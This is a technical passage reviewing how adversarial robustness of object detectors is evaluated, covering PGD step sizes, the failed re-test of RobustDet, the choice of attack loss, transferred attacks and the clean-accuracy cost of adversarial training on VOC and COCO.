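An attack with few, small steps may be unable to use its full budget. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* plots mAP on COCO for 0 to 20 attack steps at a budget of 8/255, with a step size of 0.01, or 2.55 on the 0 to 255 scale. Starting from the clean image, such an attack can change a pixel value by at most 2.55 after one step, 5.1 after two and 7.65 after three, so it needs four steps to reach the full budget. The left end of the curve therefore reflects both a larger perturbation and a longer search.

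These curves tend to flatten at the right end, but a flat curve does not prove that a detector is robust. Zhang and Wang found that the mAP of their adversarially trained detectors stayed fairly stable as the number of steps rose, and they took this as a sign of improved robustness. Dong, Wei and Lin (2022), in *Adversarially-Aware Robust Object Detector*, drew the same conclusion about their detector, RobustDet, after testing it with FGSM and with 5, 10 and 20 steps of PGD.

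But a flat curve only shows that this particular attack has stopped making progress. It may have found nearly the worst perturbation, or it may be stuck. Suppose the loss is highest when the attack raises a pixel value by 3, and the budget and step size are both 8. Starting at 0, the attack follows the gradient up to +8. There the gradient points back down, so the next step returns the pixel to 0. The attack keeps alternating between these two values, so after any even number of steps, even a thousand, the pixel is back where it started. With a step size of 2, the same attack goes to +2 and then alternates between +4 and +2, always within 1 of the best value.

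A real image has many thousands of values whose effects interact, so the attack won't cycle this neatly. But the example shows why adding steps cannot make up for a step size that is too large.

### Step size

The step size also limits which perturbations PGD can produce. Suppose the budget is 8, the attack starts from the clean image and each step is 8. Then every pixel change is −8, 0 or +8, because the projection cuts off anything larger. With a step size of 2, the change can take nine values: −8, −6, −4, −2, 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8. (Pixel values close to 0 or 255 are an exception, because of clipping.)

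A random starting point, such as the one MTD uses in training, loosens the restriction. If a pixel starts at −3 and moves up by 8, it ends at +5. If it starts at +3, the projection stops it at +8. MTD therefore trains on many intermediate changes even though its step is as large as the budget.

Li and colleagues report that earlier papers on robust detectors tested only with FGSM and with PGD whose step size equalled the budget. They call this a mild attack. They compared step sizes of one tenth, one quarter, one half and all of the budget (0.8, 2, 4 and 8 for a budget of 8) and found one quarter the most damaging. A likely reason is that 20 steps of 0.8 cover a total distance of at most 16, which leaves little room to change direction after crossing the budget once, while steps of 8 overshoot. If so, the best step size depends on the number of steps.

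They took the idea of careful tuning from AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks for testing image classifiers. They did not use AutoAttack itself because it runs slowly on detectors and some of its attacks work only for classification.

Attack settings vary a good deal between papers, even when they all call the attack "PGD". Budgets and step sizes here are on the 0 to 255 scale.

| Paper | Test data | Budget | PGD steps | Step size |
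|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Wang | VOC, COCO | 8 | 20 | 8, according to Li and colleagues |
| Chen and colleagues (2021) | VOC, COCO | 8 | 10 | 8, according to Li and colleagues |
| Dong and colleagues | VOC, COCO | 8 | 20 | 8, according to Li and colleagues |
| Li and colleagues | VOC | 8 | 20 | 2 |
| Li and colleagues | COCO | 4 | 20 | 1 |
| *SemSegBench & DetecBench* | COCO | 8 | up to 20 | 2.55 |
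| Chen, Monteuuis and Petit | BDD100k | 16 | 40 | Not given |

### RobustDet and its re-evaluation

RobustDet is the clearest example of what a poor step size can hide. Dong and colleagues wanted to avoid the large drop in clean accuracy that usually comes with adversarial training. They suspected that clean and adversarial images pull a detector's weights in different directions. To test this, they trained an MTD-trained detector a little further on a batch of one kind of image and measured its loss on a batch of the other kind. The loss went up for most images. The gradients from the two kinds of image also interfered with each other and pointed in opposite directions in some early layers.

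Their solution was to use different weights for the two kinds of image. A separate network, the adversarial image discriminator, looks at the input first and returns $M$ probabilities, $\pi_1,\dots,\pi_M$. The detector keeps $M$ versions of each convolution kernel (the small grid of weights that the network slides across an image) and mixes them in those proportions:

$$\theta = \sum_{i=1}^{M}\pi_i\,\theta_i$$

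Clean and attacked images should produce different mixtures. Training pushes the discriminator to give similar probabilities to images of the same kind and different probabilities to clean and attacked images. It measures the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence and requires a margin of 0.6. With natural logarithms, this divergence cannot exceed 0.69, so the margin requires nearly complete separation and in effect makes the discriminator close to a switch between two detectors.

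In the published results, RobustDet scored 75.4 mAP on clean VOC images, 2.1 points below the standard SSD in the same paper, and kept more than 40 mAP under all three PGD-based attacks. A variant with an added image-reconstruction loss scored 74.8 on clean images and 45.9 under A_cls. No earlier robust detector in the comparison came close to this combination of clean and robust mAP.

Li and colleagues then downloaded the released code and trained weights and repeated the test at the same budget, changing only the step size.

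| Detector and test | Clean mAP | A_cls | A_loc | CWA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RobustDet, published scores | 75.4 | 41.5 | 45.2 | 42.4 |
| RobustDet, re-tested with a step size of 2 | 75.4 | 0.7 | 3.9 | 1.0 |
| Standard SSD, same re-test | 76.2 | 1.3 | 5.3 | 1.4 |

RobustDet did slightly worse than a detector with no defence. Its clean score exactly matches the published one, so Li and colleagues probably did not load the weights wrongly or test a different version.

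They explain that the discriminator works only when the perturbation is large, so several small updates can go undetected. They do not spell out the mechanism, but a plausible one can be inferred from the numbers. A first step of 8 changes nearly every pixel by the full budget, and the discriminator has learned to recognise such images, so the detector switches to its robust kernels. Further steps of 8 are too coarse to switch it back. A first step of 2 leaves the image looking clean, so the detector keeps using its kernels for clean images, which may be no more robust than a standard SSD. The attack can then follow the gradient in small steps that damage the detections without triggering the switch. It needs little of the remaining budget, because a standard SSD has already lost nearly all its accuracy at a budget of 2.

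Dong and colleagues trained RobustDet on PGD-20 images with a budget of 8 and tested it with the same kind of attack. If the step size was also the same, the discriminator may have learned to recognise images made by one attack procedure. They tested several attacks and took the good results on CWA as evidence that the defence generalised. But CWA changes the loss and keeps the same step rule, so testing on it could not reveal this weakness.

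Some defences retain accuracy when the attack uses small steps. Li and colleagues trained their own SSD versions of MTD and CWAT, which kept 19.6 and 21.0 mAP under the A_cls attack that reduced RobustDet to 0.7 mAP. Both methods train a single set of weights, so an attack has no switch to bypass.

The re-evaluation comes from one team, but it uses public code and weights, so others can check it. Dong and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply. Li and colleagues re-tested only the version without the reconstruction loss, on VOC. The version with that loss relies on the same discriminator, as do the published COCO scores (36.7 on clean images and 20.6 under A_cls), so neither set of results is good evidence of robustness until someone re-tests it with smaller steps.

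Some later papers still accept the original results without question. In August 2026, Chen, Monteuuis and Petit wrote that RobustDet scores higher than MTD and CWAT on both clean and adversarial images, and they do not cite Li and colleagues. In their review of defences, Lébé and colleagues describe RobustDet as a way to reduce the conflict between clean and adversarial features, without mentioning that it had failed a later test. *Object Detectors in the Open Environment*, a survey by Liang, Wang and colleagues (2024), cites both the original paper and the re-evaluation. These examples are too few to show how common the problem is, but a newcomer could easily find the original score of 41.5 and miss the re-evaluated score of 0.7.

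Chen, Monteuuis and Petit also built a RobustDet version of Faster R-CNN. On BDD100k, it scored 19.8 on clean images and 6.2 under PGD-40 at a budget of 16, while the standard detector scored 30.2 and 0.2. This looks like some real robustness with a large loss of clean accuracy, whereas the original claim was robustness with almost no loss. They suggest that better training settings might improve both scores. Without the step size, though, we can't tell from the 6.2 whether the design works, and their attack already looked weak on the standard detector.

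### Adaptive attacks

An adaptive attack is one that the tester designs or tunes against the particular defence. White-box access alone does not make an attack adaptive, because a tester can have all the weights and still run an attack with settings copied from an earlier paper.

Li and colleagues call their three attacks adaptive because each follows the gradient of the final loss through the entire detector. This is a reasonable minimum, since an attack that left out the gradient through RobustDet's discriminator, for example, would miss the easiest part of the defence to exploit. A more specialised attack could add a term that favours perturbations that keep the discriminator's output close to its output on the clean image, but Li and colleagues didn't need one.

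Dong and colleagues warn that an attacker might target the discriminator, and that the wrong kernel weights would be disastrous for the detector. To guard against this, they use the training loss that separates the two kinds of image. Without it, the score under A_cls fell from 41.5 to 37.3, which they took as evidence that the loss protects the discriminator. But they tested this with the same attacks as before, so the result couldn't show whether an attack with smaller steps would succeed.

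Chen, Monteuuis and Petit show what a more deliberate test looks like. Their defence doesn't try to make the detector robust. It runs an object detector alongside a segmentation model, which outlines each object, and raises an alarm when the two disagree. The consistency score is 1 when their outputs match perfectly. For one pair of models it was 0.91 on clean images and 0.10 when PGD attacked only the detector, so a simple threshold could separate the two. An attacker who knows about the alarm would try to fool both models in the same way. The adaptive attack therefore maximises

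$$L_{total}=\beta L_{con}+(1-\beta)(L_{det}+L_{seg})$$

where $L_{det}$ and $L_{seg}$ are the losses of the two models, $L_{con}$ measures how similar their outputs are, and $\beta$ sets the balance between doing damage and avoiding the alarm.

Attacking both models without the consistency term raised the score from 0.10 to 0.34. Adding the term raised it to 0.52, while the detector's mAP was still only 1.2, so the attack had become much harder to notice and remained almost as destructive. The defence still did well even with $\beta$ at 0.995, since a random attacked image would look less consistent than a random clean one about 95% of the time. This is better evidence than a test against ordinary PGD would give, but it comes from the team that built the defence, and a stronger search might lower the figure further.

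One useful check is to run the same attack at several budgets. Any perturbation allowed at a budget of 2 is also allowed at a budget of 8, so a competent attack should never do less damage at the larger budget. If robust mAP rises as the budget grows, the attack is failing. Dong and colleagues' curves for different numbers of steps all use a budget of 8, so they don't provide this check. If the discriminator classifies slightly perturbed images as clean, RobustDet would have scored far below 41.5 at a budget of 2, even with steps as large as the budget, and its high score at 8 would have looked suspicious.

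## Which loss does the attack maximise, and how much does that change the score?

In a PGD attack, the attacker chooses which loss to maximise as well as the budget, number of steps and step size. The choice of loss can nearly halve robust mAP. When Li and colleagues tested their own SSD version of CWAT on Pascal VOC, it scored 38.5 under one PGD attack and 20.4 under another with the same settings but a different loss.

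### What each attack optimises

The three simplest attacks maximise the detector's own training losses. A_cls maximises the classification loss, A_loc maximises the box-regression loss, and the third maximises their sum.

A_cls can raise its loss by lowering the score of a correct class or by making background look like an object. A_loc's loss includes only the boxes that match a real object, so false detections on the background don't increase it.

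When an attack maximises the summed loss, a few boxes can dominate the total. Chen and colleagues give two reasons. The loss of a single box has no upper limit, so the attack can keep raising the loss of an object that the detector no longer detects correctly. A class with many boxes also outweighs a class with few. They found that such an attack often leaves some objects in an image correctly detected.

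Their class-wise attack, CWA, deals with both problems. It maximises

$$L_{CWA}=\frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\frac{1}{n_c}\sum_{j\in c}\big[\min(l_{cls,j},\beta)+\min(l_{loc,j},\beta)\big]$$

where $C$ is the number of classes in the image, $n_c$ is the number of matched default boxes of class $c$, and $l_{cls,j}$ and $l_{loc,j}$ are the two losses of box $j$. The constant $\beta$ caps each loss at 6. A classification loss of 6 means that the detector gives the right class a probability of about 0.25% ($e^{-6}$). Beyond that point, the box's classification loss stops influencing the attack.

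Suppose an image has 40 matched boxes on people and 4 on a dog. The dog gets 9% of the weight (4 of 44 boxes) in the summed loss and half in CWA.

This weighting suits mAP, which also counts every class equally. Chen and colleagues ran a version of the attack that kept the cap but dropped the per-class weights. CWAT scored 22.4 mAP against this version and 19.9 against the full CWA. Adding the weights cut AP from 15.7 to 8.7 for cats and from 29.0 to 20.7 for dining tables, but hardly changed it for people and cars. CWA also makes a bigger difference on COCO, where a typical image contains more classes. CWAT scored 14.2 there under A_cls and 9.2 under CWA.

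Two older attacks, DAG and RAP, often serve as extra tests. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection*, introduced DAG, short for Dense Adversary Generation. For each image, DAG assigns a random wrong class to every true class, so it might push all dogs towards "bus" and all chairs towards "sheep". It then minimises

$$\sum_{n}\big[f_{l_n}(x+\delta,t_n)-f_{l'_n}(x+\delta,t_n)\big]$$

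where $\delta$ is the perturbation, $f$ gives the class scores of box $t_n$, $l_n$ is its right class and $l'_n$ is the assigned wrong one. Only boxes that the detector still classifies correctly contribute to the sum. The attack stops when none are left, or after 150 steps.

DAG reduced one Faster R-CNN's mAP from 72.1 to 3.4. As a check, Xie and colleagues shuffled the perturbations at random, and the detector scored 72.0, so the damage came from the pattern of the perturbation rather than its size.

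Li, Tian and colleagues (2018), in *Robust Adversarial Perturbation on Deep Proposal-based Models*, designed RAP for two-stage detectors such as Faster R-CNN. It attacks the first stage, which proposes regions that may hold an object, so that the second stage has no good regions to classify. RAP minimises the sum of a label term and a shape term:

$$\sum_j z_j\Big[\log s_j+\sum_{k=1}^{4}(\Delta_{jk}-\tau)^2\Big]$$

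Here $s_j$ is the confidence that proposal $j$ contains an object, and the $\Delta_{jk}$ are the four corrections that should fit its box to the object. The target $\tau$ is 100,000, a value so large that it ruins the box. The switch $z_j$ is 1 for proposals with confidence above 0.4 and an IoU above 0.1 with a real object, and 0 for all others.

If this formula is taken literally, the shape term dominates, because its gradient has a factor of about 200,000, while the factor in the label term is at most 2.5. RAP may therefore be closer to A_loc than its two-part design suggests.

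Zhang and Wang ran both attacks on SSD with a budget of 8. Their steps follow the sign of the gradient, which neither original attack uses. They do not explain how they adapted RAP to SSD, which has no proposal stage. "RAP" in a paper on SSD therefore refers to a somewhat different attack from the published one.

### Why attacking one loss damages both outputs

Class scores and box positions depend on the same backbone features, so a perturbation that corrupts those features for one task usually harms the other. Non-maximum suppression also links the two tasks. Suppose the detector returns a tight box on a dog with a score of 0.9 and a loose one with a score of 0.8. Normally the tight box survives and suppresses the loose one. If an attack lowers the tight box's score to 0.7, the loose one survives instead, and localisation gets worse although neither box has moved. An attack on positions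 can also add a false detection, by moving two boxes on the same dog far enough apart that one no longer suppresses the other.

The choice of loss hardly matters for an undefended detector, because almost any attack makes it fail. Adversarial training limits the damage done through the shared features, and the differences between attacks then become much larger.

### The spread of scores for one detector

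The table gives AP50 for SSD detectors on the VOC 2007 test set at a budget of 8. The rows come from different papers with different step settings, so scores can be compared fairly only within a row.

| Detector | Tested by | Clean | A_cls | A_loc | CWA | DAG | RAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Zhang and Wang | 72.1 | 1.5 | 0.0 | – | 0.3 | 6.6 |
| MTD | Zhang and Wang | 48.0 | 29.1 | 31.9 | – | 28.5 | 44.9 |
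| CWAT | Chen and colleagues | 51.3 | 22.4 | 36.7 | 19.9 | 50.3 | – |
| CWAT | Li and colleagues | 54.2 | 21.0 | 38.5 | 20.4 | – | – |

MTD's score under attack ranges from 28.5 with DAG to 44.9 with RAP. A paper that reported only the RAP result could claim that the detector loses 3.1 points under attack, although it loses 19.5 under DAG. RAP was also the weakest of the four attacks on the standard detector.

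In the same paper, Zhang and Wang tested their COCO detectors only with RAP, and five of the six adversarially trained ones lost between 1.6 and 3.1 points. These small losses may not mean that the detectors would resist other attacks, since MTD also lost 3.1 points to RAP on VOC but about six times as much to A_cls.

A_loc also makes a detector look more robust than it is, partly because AP50 still counts a displaced box as correct if its IoU stays above 0.5. In all three papers, every adversarially trained detector had a higher AP50 under A_loc than under A_cls.

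Attacks with the same name can also differ in strength. DAG is the most damaging attack on MTD in Zhang and Wang's tests, but in Chen and colleagues' tests it lowers CWAT's score by only one point. Chen and colleagues wrote their own version of DAG for one-stage detectors, and even a standard SSD keeps part of its score under it. Their fast version of MTD scored higher under DAG (48.6) than on clean images (46.6).

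Zhang and Wang's other detectors show why the lowest score is the best summary. They trained four SSDs that differ only in the attack used during training.

| Attack used in training | A_cls | A_loc | DAG | RAP | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification loss only | 21.8 | 32.2 | 28.0 | 43.4 | 21.8 |
| Box-regression loss only | 23.7 | 26.5 | 17.2 | 43.6 | 17.2 |
| Summed loss | 18.3 | 27.2 | 26.4 | 40.8 | 18.3 |
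| MTD (the stronger of the two single-loss attacks) | 29.1 | 31.9 | 28.5 | 44.9 | 28.5 |

The detector trained on the box-regression loss looks more robust than the one trained on the classification loss under A_cls, but scores 10.8 points lower under DAG. Under RAP, all four detectors score close together, between 40.8 and 44.9.

A white-box attacker can try every attack and keep whichever works best. Each measured robust mAP is only an upper bound on the worst-case mAP, so the lowest score is the tightest bound. An average over attacks doesn't give that bound, and it depends on how many mild attacks the tester includes.

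Lébé and colleagues, for example, trained two SSDs with MTD, one of which also limits how strongly most of its layers can amplify a perturbation. They then ran A_cls, A_loc, DAG and three attacks from the TOG family, which are designed to make the detector miss objects, detect ones that aren't there or mislabel them. The budget limits the Euclidean length of the perturbation, so the scores are not comparable with those above.

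| Detector | A_cls | A_loc | DAG | TOG, invent | TOG, erase | TOG, relabel | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTD | 16.8 | 33.3 | 15.1 | 32.6 | 33.1 | 38.4 | 28.2 | 15.1 |
| MTD with limited layers | 13.2 | 31.9 | 20.3 | 36.2 | 34.7 | 53.7 | 31.7 | 13.2 |

The detector with limited layers scores higher on four of the six attacks and has the higher average, but its lowest score is slightly worse. Over the first three attacks, the averages are 21.7 and 21.8. Its higher overall average comes entirely from the TOG attacks, and mostly from the relabelling one. Lébé and colleagues fairly present the result as better generalisation to attacks not used in training, but it does not show better robustness against an attacker who is free to choose A_cls.

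The lowest score can fall but never rise as testers add attacks. A minimum over two attacks is therefore easier to keep high than a minimum over six, so a paper has to list the attacks it covers. No single attack can replace the set, because the most damaging one varies by detector. On COCO, Li and colleagues found that A_cls reduced the AP50 of their Faster R-CNN the most, while CWA was slightly more damaging to FCOS and DN-DETR. CWA can do less harm than an attack on one loss because the two gradients partly conflict.

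### The gap between loss and average precision

These attacks raise a smooth loss, and the tester hopes that AP falls as a result. PGD can't target AP directly because it needs a gradient, and AP has no useful one. AP depends on the order of the boxes and on whether each IoU passes a threshold, and a small change to the image usually alters neither.

A higher loss often lowers AP, but not always. Once the detector has missed an object, further increases in that object's loss cannot reduce AP. Lowering every confidence score by the same factor also raises the loss without changing AP.

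DAG and RAP also stop attacking a box too early. DAG drops a box as soon as some wrong class has the highest score. But SSD reports a box for every class that scores above 0.01, so the right label may still score, say, 0.3 and count towards AP. RAP drops a proposal once its confidence falls to 0.4. If Zhang and Wang kept that rule for SSD, it could help to explain why RAP did so little damage.

The second difficulty is that an attack works on one image at a time, while AP ranks boxes from the whole test set together. For example, if ten images contain one dog each and all are correctly detected, AP is 1. An attacker who may alter only one of the images has two options.

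| Attack on one image | AP on that image | AP on all ten images |
|---|---|---|
| Hide the dog | 0 | 0.90 |
| Keep the dog and add two very confident false boxes | 0.33 | 0.83 |

Hiding the dog does more damage when the image is scored alone, but the false boxes do more damage over the whole test set, because they rank above the correct boxes from all the other images and lower the precision throughout. An attacker who picked the most damaging perturbation for each image separately would therefore hide the dog, even though the false boxes would lower the test-set score more.

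An image classifier is either right or wrong about each image, and its accuracy is the average over images. Testers can therefore run several attacks on each image and count the image as robust only if the classifier is right under all of them, which gives a score no higher than the accuracy under any single attack. For a detector, a tester could keep the highest-loss perturbation for each image and compute AP on the resulting set. That would probably be a harder test than any single attack, but the AP could still be higher than under one of them.

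Robust mAP can exceed the true worst-case mAP even if the attack finds the perturbation with the highest loss. A different perturbation may lower mAP more, and better step sizes cannot fix this mismatch.

A mathematical guarantee would give a lower bound on the worst-case score, but it is hard to obtain for detectors. Lébé and colleagues explain that a proof has to cover box positions, the matching of boxes to objects and non-maximum suppression, as well as class labels. One method, median smoothing, guarantees both boxes and classes, but in its authors' tests it ran the detector 2,000 times per image. Li and colleagues say that methods with such guarantees so far work only for very small perturbations.

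(The worst case for mAP isn't always the worst case for a user, of course. In the ten-image example, the detector with the lower AP still finds every dog.)

### Transferred attacks

Transferred attacks, which reuse images built to fool another detector, are a much weaker test than white-box ones. Zhang and Wang built such images with DAG and RAP on five other detectors, and MTD scored about 49 mAP on them. This is slightly more than it scored on clean images, possibly because MTD trains only on perturbed images, so clean ones differ slightly from its training data.

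The 49 is weak evidence of robustness, because Zhang and Wang do not report how a standard SSD scores on the same images, and it might have done quite well. Even an undefended detector can lose only a few points to a transferred attack. Li, Tian and colleagues ran RAP on undefended detectors, using 3,000 COCO images. A Faster R-CNN with a VGG-16 backbone dropped from 59.2 to 5.1 under perturbations made for its own proposal network, but only to between 53.8 and 56.8 under perturbations made for four other backbones. Random noise left it at 58.7.

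Combining perturbations makes the test harder. Li, Tian and colleagues added up the perturbations from all five backbones, each at half strength, and applied the result to R-FCN, a detector they had not used to make any of the perturbations. Its mAP fell from 60.1 to 47.0, whereas the best single perturbation lowered it only to 52.0. Xie and colleagues also found that sums of different perturbations often transfer better.

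The source detector also matters. Li and colleagues transferred attacks among six adversarially trained detectors: Faster R-CNN, FCOS and DN-DETR, each with a ResNet-50 and a ConvNeXt-T backbone. For DN-DETR with a ResNet-50 backbone, the AP50 scores on COCO were as follows.

| Images | AP50 |
|---|---|
| Clean | 49.1 |
| Attacked on other detectors with a ConvNeXt-T backbone | 35.3 to 35.9 |
| Attacked on other detectors with a ResNet-50 backbone | 33.9 to 34.0 |
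| Attacked on the same detector (white-box) | 27.7 |

Attacks transferred better between detectors that shared a backbone, even when the rest of the design differed. Li and colleagues found the same pattern for their other detectors. For DN-DETR the advantage is small, at under two points.

More surprisingly, Li and colleagues' transferred attacks lowered DN-DETR's score by at least 13 points, well over half of the drop under white-box attack, while Zhang and Wang's did not lower MTD's at all. The datasets, budgets and attacks differ, but the source detectors may be the main reason. Li and colleagues made their attacks on adversarially trained detectors, which probably rely on similar features to the target. Zhang and Wang do not say how they trained their sources. All five had ResNet-50 or DarkNet-53 backbones, while the target used VGG-16, so they did not test transfer between detectors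 with the same backbone, which is easier.

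## How much clean accuracy has adversarial training cost?

In the main published results on Pascal VOC, adversarial training lowered clean AP50 by 21 to 24 points, or 27 to 33% of the standard detector's score. On COCO the drop varied more, from 12 to 25 points. An adversarially pre-trained backbone reduces the drop, but none of these detectors had one.

### What MTD and CWAT train on

MTD makes two attacked copies of each image, one for each loss, and trains on the stronger one. CWAT trains on a single copy made with the class-wise attack. Chen and colleagues gave every class equal weight, hoping to make the detector robust on all classes and not just the common ones. In their published algorithm, the class weights affect only the perturbation, and the detector still trains on the ordinary detection loss for the attacked image.

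Ten-step attacks make training slow because every step needs another pass through the network. Chen and colleagues also describe a fast version that uses each batch four times in a row. Each pass provides gradients for both the weights and the pixels, and the perturbation carries over to the next pass. Training runs for a quarter as many epochs, so total computation stays close to that of ordinary training.

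Neither method adds clean images to the training batches, which may explain part of the drop in clean accuracy. *IPG* (2025), which trains a detector against adversarial patches, uses half clean and half attacked images to protect clean accuracy, but its detector still scored lower on clean COCO images than one without adversarial training.

A more basic reason is that adversarial training discourages a detector from relying on faint detail. Suppose two neighbouring pixel values on a distant cat differ by 5, and this texture distinguishes the cat from a dog. With a budget of 2, an attacker can shrink the difference to 1 but can't reverse it. With a budget of 8, the attacker can reverse it, leaving a difference of 11 in the opposite direction. Training at a budget of 8 therefore teaches the detector to ignore the texture, although it would have helped on clean images.

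### Clean costs against each paper's own baseline

Each row below gives results from one paper, with arrows from the standard detector's score to the adversarially trained detector's. "Plain" training uses attacks on the sum of the two losses, the most direct way to transfer adversarial training from classifiers to detectors. Robust mAP is the score under A_cls, except for MTD on COCO, which Zhang and Wang tested only with RAP.

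| Data and metric | Budget | Detector and training | Clean mAP | Cost (points) | Cost (%) | Robust mAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC, AP50 | 8 | SSD, MTD (Zhang and Wang) | 72.1 → 48.0 | 24.1 | 33 | 1.5 → 29.1 |
| VOC, AP50 | 8 | SSD, plain (Zhang and Wang) | 72.1 → 38.7 | 33.4 | 46 | 1.5 → 18.3 |
| VOC, AP50 | 8 | SSD, CWAT (Chen and colleagues) | 75.2 → 51.3 | 23.9 | 32 | 1.2 → 22.4 |
| VOC, AP50 | 8 | SSD, plain (Li and colleagues) | 76.2 → 54.8 | 21.4 | 28 | 1.3 → 20.7 |
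| VOC, AP50 | 8 | Faster R-CNN, plain (Li and colleagues) | 80.4 → 58.5 | 21.9 | 27 | 0.1 → 19.0 |
| COCO, AP50 | 8 | SSD, MTD (Zhang and Wang) | 39.8 → 27.8 | 12.0 | 30 | 2.8 → 16.5 (RAP) |
| COCO, AP50 | 8 | SSD, CWAT (Chen and colleagues) | 45.1 → 23.7 | 21.4 | 47 | 3.0 → 14.2 |
| COCO AP | 4 | Faster R-CNN, plain (Li and colleagues) | 40.5 → 24.4 | 16.1 | 40 | 0.0 → 10.6 |
| COCO AP | 4 | FCOS, plain (Li and colleagues) | 41.9 → 22.6 | 19.3 | 46 | 0.5 → 10.7 |
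| COCO AP | 4 | DN-DETR, plain (Li and colleagues) | 41.4 → 28.4 | 13.0 | 31 | 0.1 → 11.0 |

On VOC, four of the five drops in clean accuracy are between 21.4 and 24.1 points. Li and colleagues also trained MTD and CWAT versions of their two detectors, which lost between 20.4 and 22.2 points. The choice between plain adversarial training, MTD and CWAT changed the drop by less than two points for either detector.

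Zhang and Wang's plain adversarial training is the exception on VOC: it lowered clean accuracy by 33.4 points. They blame the conflict between the gradients of the two losses, but that can't be the whole explanation, because Li and colleagues also attacked the summed loss and their SSD lost only 21.4 points.

The starting weights may matter more. Zhang and Wang trained all their detectors from scratch, while Li and colleagues first trained a standard detector on VOC and then continued with adversarial training. When Li and colleagues skipped the first stage and started from a backbone with ordinary ImageNet pre-training, the clean AP50 of their Faster R-CNN was 44.6 instead of 58.5, which raised the loss in clean accuracy from 21.9 to 35.8 points. The optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates, also made a difference. Those scores used stochastic gradient descent. With AdamW,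 another common optimiser, clean AP50 was 48.4 without the first stage and 54.2 with it.

On COCO, Li and colleagues' detectors lost 21.0 (Faster R-CNN), 25.3 (FCOS) and 17.1 (DN-DETR) points of AP50, even though their budget was half that of the SSD rows. MTD lost far less, 12.0 points, but that figure is hard to rely on because Chen and colleagues' own versions of MTD lost more than 20 points on COCO.

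Standard detectors score lower on COCO than on VOC, so a similar loss in points is a larger share of the score. CWAT lowered clean accuracy by 23.9 points on VOC (32% of the standard score) and 21.4 points on COCO (47%). Faster R-CNN lost 27% of its AP50 on VOC at a budget of 8 and 34% on COCO at a budget of 4.

### The cost by metric and object size

The metric also affects the size of the loss. On COCO, Faster R-CNN lost 40% of its clean COCO AP but 34% of its clean AP50. This table shows how much of their clean AP Li and colleagues' three detectors each lost, as a percentage.

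| Detector | COCO AP | AP50 | AP75 | AP, small | AP, medium | AP, large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 40 | 34 | 42 | 46 | 40 | 39 |
| FCOS | 46 | 42 | 48 | 53 | 47 | 46 |
| DN-DETR | 31 | 28 | 32 | 45 | 31 | 28 |

All three lost a larger share of their AP75 than of their AP50. So adversarial training makes a detector find fewer objects and place its boxes less accurately, even on clean images.

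Adversarial training reduced AP by the largest percentage on small objects. DN-DETR lost 45% of its AP on small objects but only 28% on large ones. This fits the idea that adversarial training discourages detectors from using faint detail, since small objects provide little else. In AP points, the losses were greatest on large objects, where the standard detectors had higher AP.

Adversarial training also changed the detectors' ranking, moving FCOS from the highest clean COCO AP of the three to the lowest. After adversarial training, all three had almost the same COCO AP under A_cls, between 10.6 and 11.0, but DN-DETR had lost 13.0 points of clean AP and FCOS had lost 19.3. A detector's clean AP beforehand was therefore a poor guide to which one to choose.

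### What the lost points bought

On VOC, MTD gained 27.6 points of robust mAP and lost 24.1 points on clean images. CWAT and the two detectors of Li and colleagues gained 19 to 21 points and lost 21 to 24. MTD has the highest ratio of gain to loss, but Zhang and Wang tested it with a milder attack than Li and colleagues used, with a step size equal to the whole perturbation budget. On COCO, Li and colleagues' detectors gained less, 10 to 11 points of AP, and lost 13 to 19.

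One way to compare the gain and the loss is to ask how often an attacker would have to strike before the adversarially trained detector had the higher average score. If $q$ is the share of images under attack, the two detectors break even when

$$q=\frac{\text{clean cost}}{\text{clean cost}+\text{gain in robust mAP}}$$

On VOC, this share is $24.1/(24.1+27.6)$, or about 47%, for MTD and 52 to 54% for CWAT and for the detectors from Li and colleagues. On COCO, it is 54% for DN-DETR, 60% for Faster R-CNN, 65% for FCOS and 66% for CWAT.

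These percentages are rough, since the mAP of a mixed test set is not exactly the weighted average of two separate scores. A stronger attack would lower the gain and raise the break-even point. Few systems face attacks on half their images, so adversarial training rarely improves average accuracy. It is usually justified only if mistakes on attacked images do much more harm than ordinary ones, as they might if someone were trying to make a car miss a pedestrian.

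A small loss of clean accuracy can also mean that the defence does nothing. RobustDet lost only 0.8 points, but it failed Li and colleagues' re-test.

### Training settings at the same budget

The drop in clean accuracy depends strongly on the perturbation budget used in training. With a budget of zero, adversarial training is the same as ordinary training and doesn't reduce clean accuracy. As the budget grows, an attacker can reverse more of the detail that the detector would otherwise use. A reported drop is therefore hard to interpret without the training budget, just as robust mAP is hard to interpret without the attack used to measure it.

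The budget alone does not determine how much clean accuracy falls. In one experiment, Chen and colleagues trained several SSDs on VOC at a budget of 8, without CWAT's class weights, and changed only the caps on the two losses that the training attack is meant to raise. The standard SSD scored 75.2 on clean images.

| Cap on the losses | Clean mAP | Clean cost | A_cls | A_loc | CWA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
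| 2 | 53.5 | 21.7 | 19.1 | 29.7 | 13.2 |
| 4 | 47.7 | 27.5 | 19.0 | 32.7 | 18.3 |
| 6 | 43.0 | 32.2 | 21.8 | 33.4 | 19.7 |
| 8 | 34.3 | 40.9 | 20.4 | 33.1 | 18.9 |
| None | 46.9 | 28.3 | 17.3 | 31.0 | 16.5 |
| 2 (classification), 6 (box regression) | 52.9 | 22.3 | 22.6 | 30.2 | 14.6 |

The drop in clean accuracy ranges from 21.7 to 40.9 points, a much wider spread than the gap between MTD and CWAT. A lower cap should make the training attack milder and the drop smaller, and the results for caps of 2 to 8 follow that pattern. The detector trained without a cap should have lost the most clean accuracy, but it did not. Chen and colleagues give one result per setting, so it is unclear how much of this variation is due to chance.

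A larger loss of clean accuracy did not always bring more robustness. Raising the cap from 6 to 8 lowered clean mAP by another 8.7 points and also slightly lowered the scores under all three attacks.

The choice of test attack can also affect how large a drop in clean accuracy a paper reports. Of these six detectors, the one with different caps for the two losses does best under A_cls, and its clean accuracy drops by 22.3 points. The one with a cap of 6 does best under CWA, and its clean accuracy drops by 32.2 points. Chen and colleagues chose a cap of 6 for their later methods. A team that tuned its training against A_cls alone could have reported a drop about ten points smaller, but its detector would have been weaker against CWA.

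### When training and test budgets differ

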